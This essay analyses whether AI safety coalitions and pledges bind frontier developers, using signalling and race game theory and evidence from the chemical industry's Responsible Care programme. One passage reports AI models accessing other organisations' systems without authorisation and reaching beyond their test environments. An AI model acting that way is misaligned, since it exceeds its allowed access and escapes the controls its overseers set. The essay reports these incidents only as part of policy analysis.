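# Do AI industry safety coalitions bind their members, or only signal good intentions?

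## The coalitions, and what it means to call them cheap or costly

AI safety coalitions are arrangements in which companies that develop artificial intelligence act or speak together on safety. Some have offices and staff, while others consist only of a signed text. The most important members are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People disagree about whether joining is the start of industry self-regulation or a way for companies to appear united while each carries on as before. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed an AI safety accord that Trump called "morally binding". It has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

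Eight coalitions make up most of the record.

| Date | Coalition | Kind | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | Consortium | Founded by Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft; charities and universities joined later |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Joint pledge | Seven companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Consortium | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
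| December 2023 | AI Alliance | Consortium | Launched by IBM and Meta, with universities and smaller firms, to promote open AI development |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Joint pledge | Sixteen companies at first, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Joint pledge | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia |
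| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Joint pledge, loosely | Companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |
| Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |

A consortium is a standing organisation with members, staff and a budget. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices, advances research and helps companies share information with governments and academics. A joint pledge is a text that several companies sign. It has no organisation of its own, so nobody is responsible for noticing when a company fails to keep it.

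A standards body writes rules for its members, and the stronger kind also inspects and punishes them. The one for frontier AI is still being planned. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that work on it had begun, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. Their model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set rules for how developers test models before release, how they report incidents, and which outside auditors are qualified to check them. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of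 its enforcement powers, which will determine whether it resembles FINRA in more than structure.

The Dumfries House Principles are hard to classify. King Charles III gathered AI executives at a Scottish country house in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and published ten principles in December. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in listing Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), says company representatives were "on hand" at the publication but doesn't mention signatures. A Bulgarian version of an Agence France-Presse report, 24 Chasa's *Крал Чарлз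 III приветства приемането на 10 принципа за по-добро регулиране*, describes the framework as non-binding. If signing had committed the companies to much, the coverage would probably have made clear who signed.

### Why developers would want to act together

Suppose two developers each have a model ready in March, and each would like two more months to test it. If only one waits, its competitor gains two months of sales and publicity. So both may release in March, although each would prefer that both wait until May. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the general pattern a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Anthropic, which Amodei runs, gave investors the same warning in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. In the risk factors, the company cautioned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative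 to competitors", a line quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

Game theorists have formal models of when an agreement to wait together solves the problem. The difficulty is that once one developer promises to wait until May, the other has even more to gain by releasing in March, because it would face no competing release. A promise therefore calms the fear of losing ground only if each side can see what the other is doing, can punish a breach, or has its own reason to keep its word.

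Until 2026 Amodei put more weight on a different remedy, which needs no agreement. One company adopts a careful practice and gains from it, and rivals copy it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. That is plausible for anything recruits or customers reward, but much less plausible for a long delay, which gives rivals what they are competing for. By September 2026 Amodei was arguing that companies had to slow the pace of capability improvements as well as compete on safety.

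Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Zuckerberg thinks developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. A company that would take care anyway gives up nothing by promising to do so. Zuckerberg signed the White House accord the same month, which is consistent with his view, since someone who holds it can expect to give up very little by signing such a text.

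Some motives have less to do with racing. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government would step in any further. It also cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who doubted that new bodies solve much and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

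### Cheap talk, costly signals, constraints and depth

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. An example is "We must have lunch some time", said between acquaintances. The speaker may mean it, but someone who didn't would say the same words, so the listener learns little.

A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a company because a different kind of company would find it too expensive to copy. An everyday example is a used-car dealer's two-year warranty. A dealer with sound cars expects few repairs and can afford the offer, while a dealer with bad ones would go broke on it, so the buyer learns something about the cars from the warranty alone. An act can be expensive without being a costly signal. A chief executive's trip to Dumfries House costs a careless company the same as a careful one, so an observer can't tell from the trip which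 kind of company has come.

A constraint makes some later choice impossible or less attractive. Unlike a signal, it works even if nobody draws conclusions from it. A guest who hands over the car keys before the first drink will find it harder to drive home drunk, whatever others at the party think of the guest's character. One act can be both a signal and a constraint. The dealer's warranty, for example, is a signal to the buyer today and also obliges the dealer to pay if the gearbox fails next year.

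Depth is how far an agreement moves its members from what they would have done without it. A household's agreement to keep the heating off is shallow in July, when it would have done so anyway, and deep in January. The household will keep the July agreement without fail, so a high rate of kept promises is, by itself, weak evidence that the promises changed what members did.

### Two questions inside one

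Asking whether coalitions bind their members or only signal good intentions combines two separate questions, whether membership costs a company anything and whether it changes what the company does. All four combinations of answers can occur, although people tend to assume that costly membership changes a company's behavior and cheap membership does not.

The planners of the Standards Authority say they want membership to be costly and to change conduct, and they point to FINRA as an example. With few exceptions, American firms that sell securities to the public must join FINRA, pay its fees and put their salespeople through qualifying exams. Anyone who fails the exam can't sell. How well the system protects investors is debatable, but membership has a real cost and changes at least some conduct.

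A company can also spend a good deal without changing its behavior. Suppose a developer hires an external auditor under the White House accord, sets up a board committee to receive the auditor's reports, and pays for the lawyers and staff time, but still releases every model on the date and with the safeguards it had already planned. The arrangement might signal good intentions, if a careless developer would not dare let an auditor in, but it would not constrain what the developer does.

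Cheap coordination can still be very useful. Two friends who agree by text to meet at the station's north entrance are relying on cheap talk, and it works because neither gains by going to the south entrance. Some safety problems are similar. If developers describe their dangerous-capability tests in different terms, nobody can compare the results. A shared vocabulary takes little effort to adopt, and no developer has a reason to abandon it. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report on capability assessments, which test for abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, is an attempt at this kind of coordination. So is a common format for incident reports, but only in part, because a developer that readily agrees to the format may still be reluctant to fill it in truthfully after an embarrassing accident.

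The remaining category is commitments that are both cheap and empty. The Dumfries House Principles include one, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026): "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." It is hard to picture a company being caught breaking this, or having to change its plans to keep it. Other parts of the document are more demanding, including a call for rigorous testing before deployment, and a text this new may still lead to something firmer. However, it was not intended to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the launch statement carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

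### Cost compared with what?

"Cost" here means cost beyond what the company would have borne anyway. A developer that already employs forty safety testers adds nothing to its wage bill by signing a pledge to maintain a testing team. If the pledge leads the developer to hire ten more testers, its cost is their salaries plus whatever delay the extra testing causes.

This principle is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would have done otherwise. The signatories of the White House accord, for example, commit to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and board oversight. They do so "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That wording may show resolve, but it is equally consistent with the companies having already decided on these measures,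 in which case the accord required almost nothing extra of them.

The timing also makes the accord's effect harder to isolate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) recounts several disclosures that preceded it. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments. Such incidents give a company good reason to tighten its controls even without an accord. If all six signatories tighten theirs this winter, alarm over these incidents may explain the change as well as the accord does.

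Deadlines help a little. LaCasse reports that in December 2026 the White House task force and the developers agreed on a deadline of 31 December for internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and review committees. Nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses them. But the deadlines let outsiders check which companies had an evaluator in September and which acquired one just before the deadline. If several did so at the last minute, that would be some evidence that the accord influenced them.

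The same puzzle arises when a company acts alone, and more detail is available there. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. One step was to postpone pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the November date, so Anthropic is the only source for both the original plan and the delay. This is a good objection, because a company that had postponed nothing could have made the same claim. To outsiders, the claim is therefore close to cheap talk, even if it is true.

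Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its S-1 filing, that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. The claim is more credible there than in the essay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

Anthropic may also have benefited from the delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, and Tech Trenches acknowledges that the two effects cannot be separated. Even if the delay pleased investors, it could still have been sincere, just as a dealer can offer a real warranty and hope to sell more cars. But the delay distinguishes a careful company from a careless one only if the careless one could not have gained the same reward for the same sacrifice. It probably could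 have, because only the company can see the start date.

Anthropic postponed its own training run, though no agreement with rivals required it to. Whatever it lost through the delay belongs in the baseline for judging the coalitions it has joined, because a coalition can be credited only with caution that its members would not have shown on their own.

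## Game theory on promises, signals and agreements

Outsiders can't see what an AI developer would have done without a pledge, but they can reason about its incentives. They can ask whether a careless company would also find the pledge worth signing, and whether a company that signed would gain by breaking it. Economists and political scientists had tools for both questions long before the race to build AI, and since 2013 researchers have applied them to it.

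### What joining can reveal

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) concerns employers who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. Spence supposed that able people find it easier to get a degree. If so, a degree can identify them even if it taught them nothing useful, because less able people wouldn't think the higher wage worth the trouble. Likewise, membership in a coalition separates careful companies from careless ones only if being believed is worth the burden of joining for a careful company but not for a careless one.

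Suppose a reputation for care is worth 5 to any developer, because it attracts customers and recruits and makes legislators less inclined to pass a law. A coalition requires each member to admit an external evaluator. A careful developer loses 2 by doing this, mostly in staff time, while a careless one loses 8 because the evaluator will find problems that take months to fix. On balance, the careful developer gains 3 by joining and the careless one would lose 3. Only the careful one joins, so outsiders can trust that members are careful.

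Suppose the coalition drops the evaluator and asks only for a signature and some attendance at meetings, which costs either company 1. If outsiders took membership as proof of care, it would be worth 5 to each company, a net gain of 4, so both join and outsiders learn nothing from the membership list. Once outsiders realise this, membership is no longer worth 5. It may still be worth more than 1, though, because a company that stays out when everyone else has joined looks suspicious. Companies can then keep joining even though membership reveals nothing about them.

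A higher flat fee wouldn't help tell the two companies apart, because both join at a fee of 4 and neither joins at 6. A consortium's large budget is therefore weak evidence about the character of the companies that fund it.

Even unequal costs may not show which company is careless if the careless one gains more from being believed. A developer with a poor safety record has more to fear from regulators and the press. If a good reputation were worth 9 to that developer, it would accept the evaluator at a cost of 8, and outsiders would again be unable to tell the two companies apart.

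James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways in which governments make threats and promises credible. A government sinks costs when it spends money in advance that it can't recover whatever it does next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it doesn't follow through, for example by making a public vow that voters would punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war.

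The money a developer spends on a year of outside testing is a sunk cost, but a pledge binds a developer only to the extent that breaking it has consequences. Suppose a company loses 6 in trust and business if it is caught breaking its pledge. A careful company that expects to keep the pledge loses nothing by signing. A careless company that expects to break it gains 5 by signing, so it would stay out if every breach were caught. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, its expected loss is 3 and it signs. They would have to catch more than five in six to keep it away, which seems unlikely for a joint pledge that nobody has the job of checking.

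### Two games about waiting

Each company also has to decide whether to wait with only the other's promise to do the same. Suppose two developers can each either be cautious and finish testing or race to release. Each gets 4 if both are cautious and 2 if both race. If only one races, the cautious one gets 0. The outcome then depends on what the lone racer gets, which is 3 in the first game and 5 in the second.

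| What a company does | Its payoff if the rival is cautious | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Is cautious (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Races, first game | 3 | 2 |
| Races, second game | 5 | 2 |

In the first game, a company does best to copy its rival. It gets 4 from caution and 3 from racing if the rival is cautious, but 0 from caution and 2 from racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. In the second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both were cautious.

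Talk can help in the first game, because a company there will be cautious if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be cautious, the expected payoff is 4*p* for caution and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing. Caution is better once *p* exceeds two thirds, so a company will switch from racing to caution if a promise raises its confidence from 50% to 80%. In the second game, the expected payoff for racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability, so a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would be cautious.

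Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) generalises this. In their model, one party knows something and sends a costless message to another, who then acts. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the message can convey, and if their interests are too far apart it conveys nothing. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) adds two terms. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. A promise of caution is self-committing in the first game, since a company whose rival waits does best to wait too, but in the second game it is neither self-committing nor self-signalling.

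Robert Aumann, in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), raised an objection that applies even to the first game. A company that plans to race gets 3 if its rival is cautious and 2 if its rival races, so it will promise caution to encourage its rival to be cautious. A company that plans to be cautious will make the same promise, so the promise is no evidence of what the company making it will do. The friends meeting at the station don't have this problem, because someone who plans to wait at the south entrance gains nothing by sending the other to the north one.

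One reply to Aumann is that a company that expects its rival to believe the promise does best to keep it, since keeping it yields 4 and breaking it yields 3. The company would lie only if it already doubted that its promise would work. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument strong but suspected that talk would often help anyway. For AI developers, however, the objection is hard to escape. A rival's caution gives a racing developer a head start and also lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both, so it is hard to think of a developer that would prefer its rivals to race. Anyone who hears a promise of caution therefore needs some other reason to believe it.

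Executives' public statements don't reveal which game they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. An executive in either game could say this sincerely, because mutual caution beats mutual racing in both. Knowing whether they would still pause if they could secretly carry on would be more informative.

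Modellers also disagree about whether self-interest favours restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between economies as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a side that pauses alone always loses ground. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead lets the size of the winner's advantage vary, and its subtitle suggests that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Both papers are about countries, but anyone modelling companies must also decide how large the winner's advantage is, and much of the conclusion depends on that decision.

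Changing the payoffs can do what talk alone can't. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, used a table like the one above with letters in place of numbers. They identified five things that make cooperation likelier:

- each company is more confident that the other will cooperate;
- mutual caution is worth more;
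- a company that is cautious alone loses less;
- a company that races alone gains less;
- mutual racing is worse for both.

Liability for reckless releases, for instance, could cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3, which would turn the second game into the first. A coalition can also help without punishing anyone. If members share testing tools, a company that waits alone loses less time, and its payoff might rise from 0 to 1. In the first game, the confidence it needs before it will wait would then fall from two thirds to one half.

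Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify. They assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they treat companies as caring only about profit, which they call a worst case and don't find plausible. In their model, companies either cooperate or don't, and each knows exactly what the other has done. They point out that in practice an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company is keeping it. Vagueness therefore weakens any arrangement that relies on companies reacting to breaches.

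### Repeating the game, and noticing a cheat late

Developers release one model after another, so a company that breaks its word will face the same rivals next time. Suppose the two companies play the second game indefinitely, and each is cautious until the other races, then races forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it keeps both companies cautious depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if a company is impatient or thinks there may be no next round.

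A company that keeps its promise gets 4 every round, a stream worth 4/(1 − δ) today. If its rival sees a cheat at once and races from the next round on, a cheat gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that caution is at least as good when

4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

Now suppose the rival needs four rounds to notice. The cheat gets 5 four times before falling to 2, and the condition becomes

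4 ≥ 5(1 − δ⁴) + 2δ⁴.

This requires δ⁴ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.76. Other lags follow in the same way.

| Rounds in which the cheat gets 5 | Lowest discount factor at which caution holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

Ordinary commercial impatience wouldn't break the agreement. If a round is three months, a company that discounts future profits at 15% a year has a discount factor of about 0.97 per round, and the agreement would hold even if rivals took seven years to notice a breach. A belief that the race will end soon is much more dangerous. If executives see a 30% chance each quarter that some company will pull ahead for good, the factor drops to about 0.68, and the agreement holds if rivals notice a breach within six months but fails if they take a year.

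Monitoring therefore matters most when companies think the finish is near. Outsiders can see a model when it is released, but by then the developer may have been training it for months. To check a promise about training or internal use, someone must be able to look inside the company before release.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a fuller model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from 0 to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β.

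The hazard in this model is a single number that summarises how much the danger reduces the value of racing from the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing (keeping to the threshold), their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that paces alone against a racing rival gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard is below the first figure, two firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain pacing. When it is above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The model counts only lost profits, and its authors note that firms that cared about harm to the rest of society would find pacing easier to sustain.

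Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until deployment. At intermediate hazards, pacing holds only if the gap between development and deployment is short enough. A firm that cheats uses the gap to build a lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing. In the simple repeated game, by contrast, discovery puts the firms level again. At high hazards, pacing can hold however long the gap is. They suggest that firms could shorten the gap by admitting an embedded evaluator, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

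But faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing but can't restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When firms suspect that a rival may be the sort that never stops, faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. With intermediate trust, a moderate improvement in detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though a large enough improvement restores it. A coalition that asks members to act on the same date gives them less opportunity to wait for each other.

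Even with perfect monitoring, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two companies each expect the other to race, both will race in every round, however patient they are. Under the grim trigger, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. Askell and colleagues mention forgiveness as a way to stop a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between countries, notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, while false findings and private monitoring could make it harder.

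### Why companies may keep an agreement that asks little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. As an agreement gets deeper, its members usually gain more from cheating, so they need a stronger threat of punishment to keep each other honest. Other scholars had inferred that enforcement matters little because governments keep most of their treaties without much threat of punishment, but Downs and colleagues replied that many treaties are shallow.

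The second game illustrates how a more valuable agreement can be harder to sustain. Under the agreement to be cautious, a company could gain an extra 1 per round by cheating while its rival waited, so a fine of more than 1 would be enough to deter it. If a more ambitious agreement gave each company 6 when both kept it and gave a lone cheat 9, the fine would have to exceed 3. Without a fine, the companies would need a discount factor of at least 0.43 if they noticed cheating at once, and 0.81 if it took them four rounds.

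A pledge with a higher compliance rate can therefore have changed conduct less. Suppose ten companies promise to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Eight have already published one, and the other two now do so. Compliance is 100%, and the pledge has changed the conduct of at most two companies. Ten other companies promise to delay their next release two months past the planned date, and six do, for a compliance rate of only 60%. Yet this pledge may have delayed as many as six releases by two months each.

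A well-kept agreement isn't necessarily shallow. Companies might keep a demanding promise because they see that everyone is better off for it, as in the stag hunt. A shallow agreement can also be a sensible start if companies use it to find out whether their rivals keep small promises before relying on larger ones.

### Models of the AI race

Later work most often starts from the model in Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, which first appeared in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build an advanced AI. Each has some level of skill and decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The less safety the winner has kept, the more likely a disaster is. The teams also differ in enmity, meaning how bad each would find it if another team won. At the highest level of enmity, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. More teams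 and more enmity both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close knows that cutting corners could decide the race.

This appears to contradict *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where openness about capabilities helps firms hold back. The difference is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model move only once, so none can respond when another speeds up. Whether coalition members should tell each other how strong their unreleased models are may therefore depend on whether they would have time to respond to a breach.

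In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) uses the enmity result to argue that collaboration can reduce hostility between developers and so produce better outcomes. That may be true, but Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as given. Their model shows what would happen if enmity fell, but not whether joint projects or regular meetings would reduce it.

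Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three developers, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. In the model, racing developers use half and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

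The gap is wide because a racing developer counts only a third of the extra hazard it creates, while speed improves its chance of winning the market. It will accept another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again. Restraint by one developer also achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals only partly slow down.

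Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, and finds that the accord would not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce the danger by pushing companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if developers did not respond by putting more computing power into capabilities too. With a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

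These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as an illustration and the upper end of a range. Gan also chose the strength of competition that makes three racing developers spend exactly half their computing power on capabilities, so the model is not evidence that real companies race that hard. No strength of competition produces that one-half share if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

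Gan is more pessimistic about pledges than Fudenberg and Koh partly because each developer in Gan's model picks one research share for the whole period, so none can threaten to speed up if another cheats. Real companies could make that threat, but they might not have time to carry it out. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the progress in capabilities takes about three months and accounts for three quarters of the hazard. If rivals took three months to notice a breach at that stage, they would learn of it after most of the danger had passed or the disaster had happened.

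Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, because in their model companies can be punished for breaking an agreement. They simulate a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well. Working safely costs more and is slower. Before a race, two developers can agree to work safely, but the agreement stands only if both accept. If a developer agrees and then takes risks, its partner or an outside institution may slow its development, whereas a developer that refuses to agree can take risks without penalty.

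When unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the model has a dilemma if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Developers would do better collectively by being safe, but left to themselves, most would drift towards taking risks. Agreements backed by punishment reduce unsafe behaviour in this range. In much of this range, the most successful strategy is to make an agreement, keep it and punish partners who break it. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the developer being punished, some developers that sign the agreement and then ignore it survive.

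When the chance of disaster is below 33%, Han and colleagues consider risk-taking the better collective outcome, and they count it as a benefit of voluntary agreements that non-signatories escape punishment. That judgement depends on their model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk and harms no bystanders. It does not imply that a 30% chance of an accident affecting the public would be acceptable.

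The optimistic result also requires that developers can slow down one that cheats, and it is unclear how one company could slow down another. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, might have some power to do this to other signatories of the White House accord, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties. Without penalties, a company that plans to ignore its promise has little reason to refuse to sign.

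All these models treat a company as one decision-maker with known payoffs. In a real company, a chief executive may want to wait while investors want a release, and staff may threaten to leave over either decision. The models also tend to have few players, who are similar to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's two models each have two firms, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. With two players, each knows whom to blame and punish, but this is harder to work out in an industry with several frontier developers in more than one country.

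People in a race also don't necessarily behave as the equilibrium predicts. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' risk-taking was related to what their opponent did, who was ahead and how the first round had gone. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the players endangered only themselves. Still, if companies behave similarly, an agreement could be most at risk when one member has just fallen behind, even if the long-run payoffs have not changed.

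Nobody has measured whether an AI company that races alone gets a payoff equivalent to 3 or to 5, and measuring this would be hard because companies have reasons to misstate how much they would gain. Detection lags are easier to study because, once a breach comes to light, investigators can often establish when it began and when outsiders first learned of it.

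## What studies of self-regulation in other industries found

Most AI coalitions are too young for anyone to have measured their effect on members' conduct, but other industries have regulated themselves for decades. In the chemical industry, enough companies stayed outside the main programme that researchers could compare members with non-members.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak badly damaged the whole industry's reputation, because most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

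King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices but required no particular result. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and submitted the results with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

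The programme might have worked anyway, because executives met regularly and those from lagging companies could learn from their peers or be embarrassed in front of them. But a company with a poor record could also join so that, after an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence of care, whether or not it had been careful.

To see which happened, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American factories report to the government how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally release in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that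 figure.

The 130 companies in the sample that belonged in 1990 were larger and better known than the rest. They also tended to be in dirtier lines of business, and they released more pollution than similar companies in the same line.

From 1990 to 1996, Responsible Care members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. Compared with 1987 to 1989, non-members sped up their annual reductions in total emissions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have led to more improvement among non-members than members, perhaps by directing critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

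The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have reported large reductions by its members even if the programme had caused none of them. Similarly, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but only for members. Without a figure for similar non-members, that fall is not evidence that the programme works.

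### When the dirtier companies join

Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the two groups differed before anyone joined. If companies with old, dirty plants join to deflect criticism, and those plants are harder to clean up, members will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. Conversely, a useless programme will look effective if companies that already plan to cut pollution are more eager to join.

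King and Lenox adjusted for each company's size, line of business, public profile and existing pollution. They also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, to remove the effect of any lasting differences between companies. In this comparison, companies still appeared to improve more slowly as members, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, partly because few companies joined or left. They were therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

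In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought even this was hard to conclude. They pointed out that King and Lenox had relied on factories' own unreliable reports of how their output had changed. A factory whose output had fallen by 20% might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

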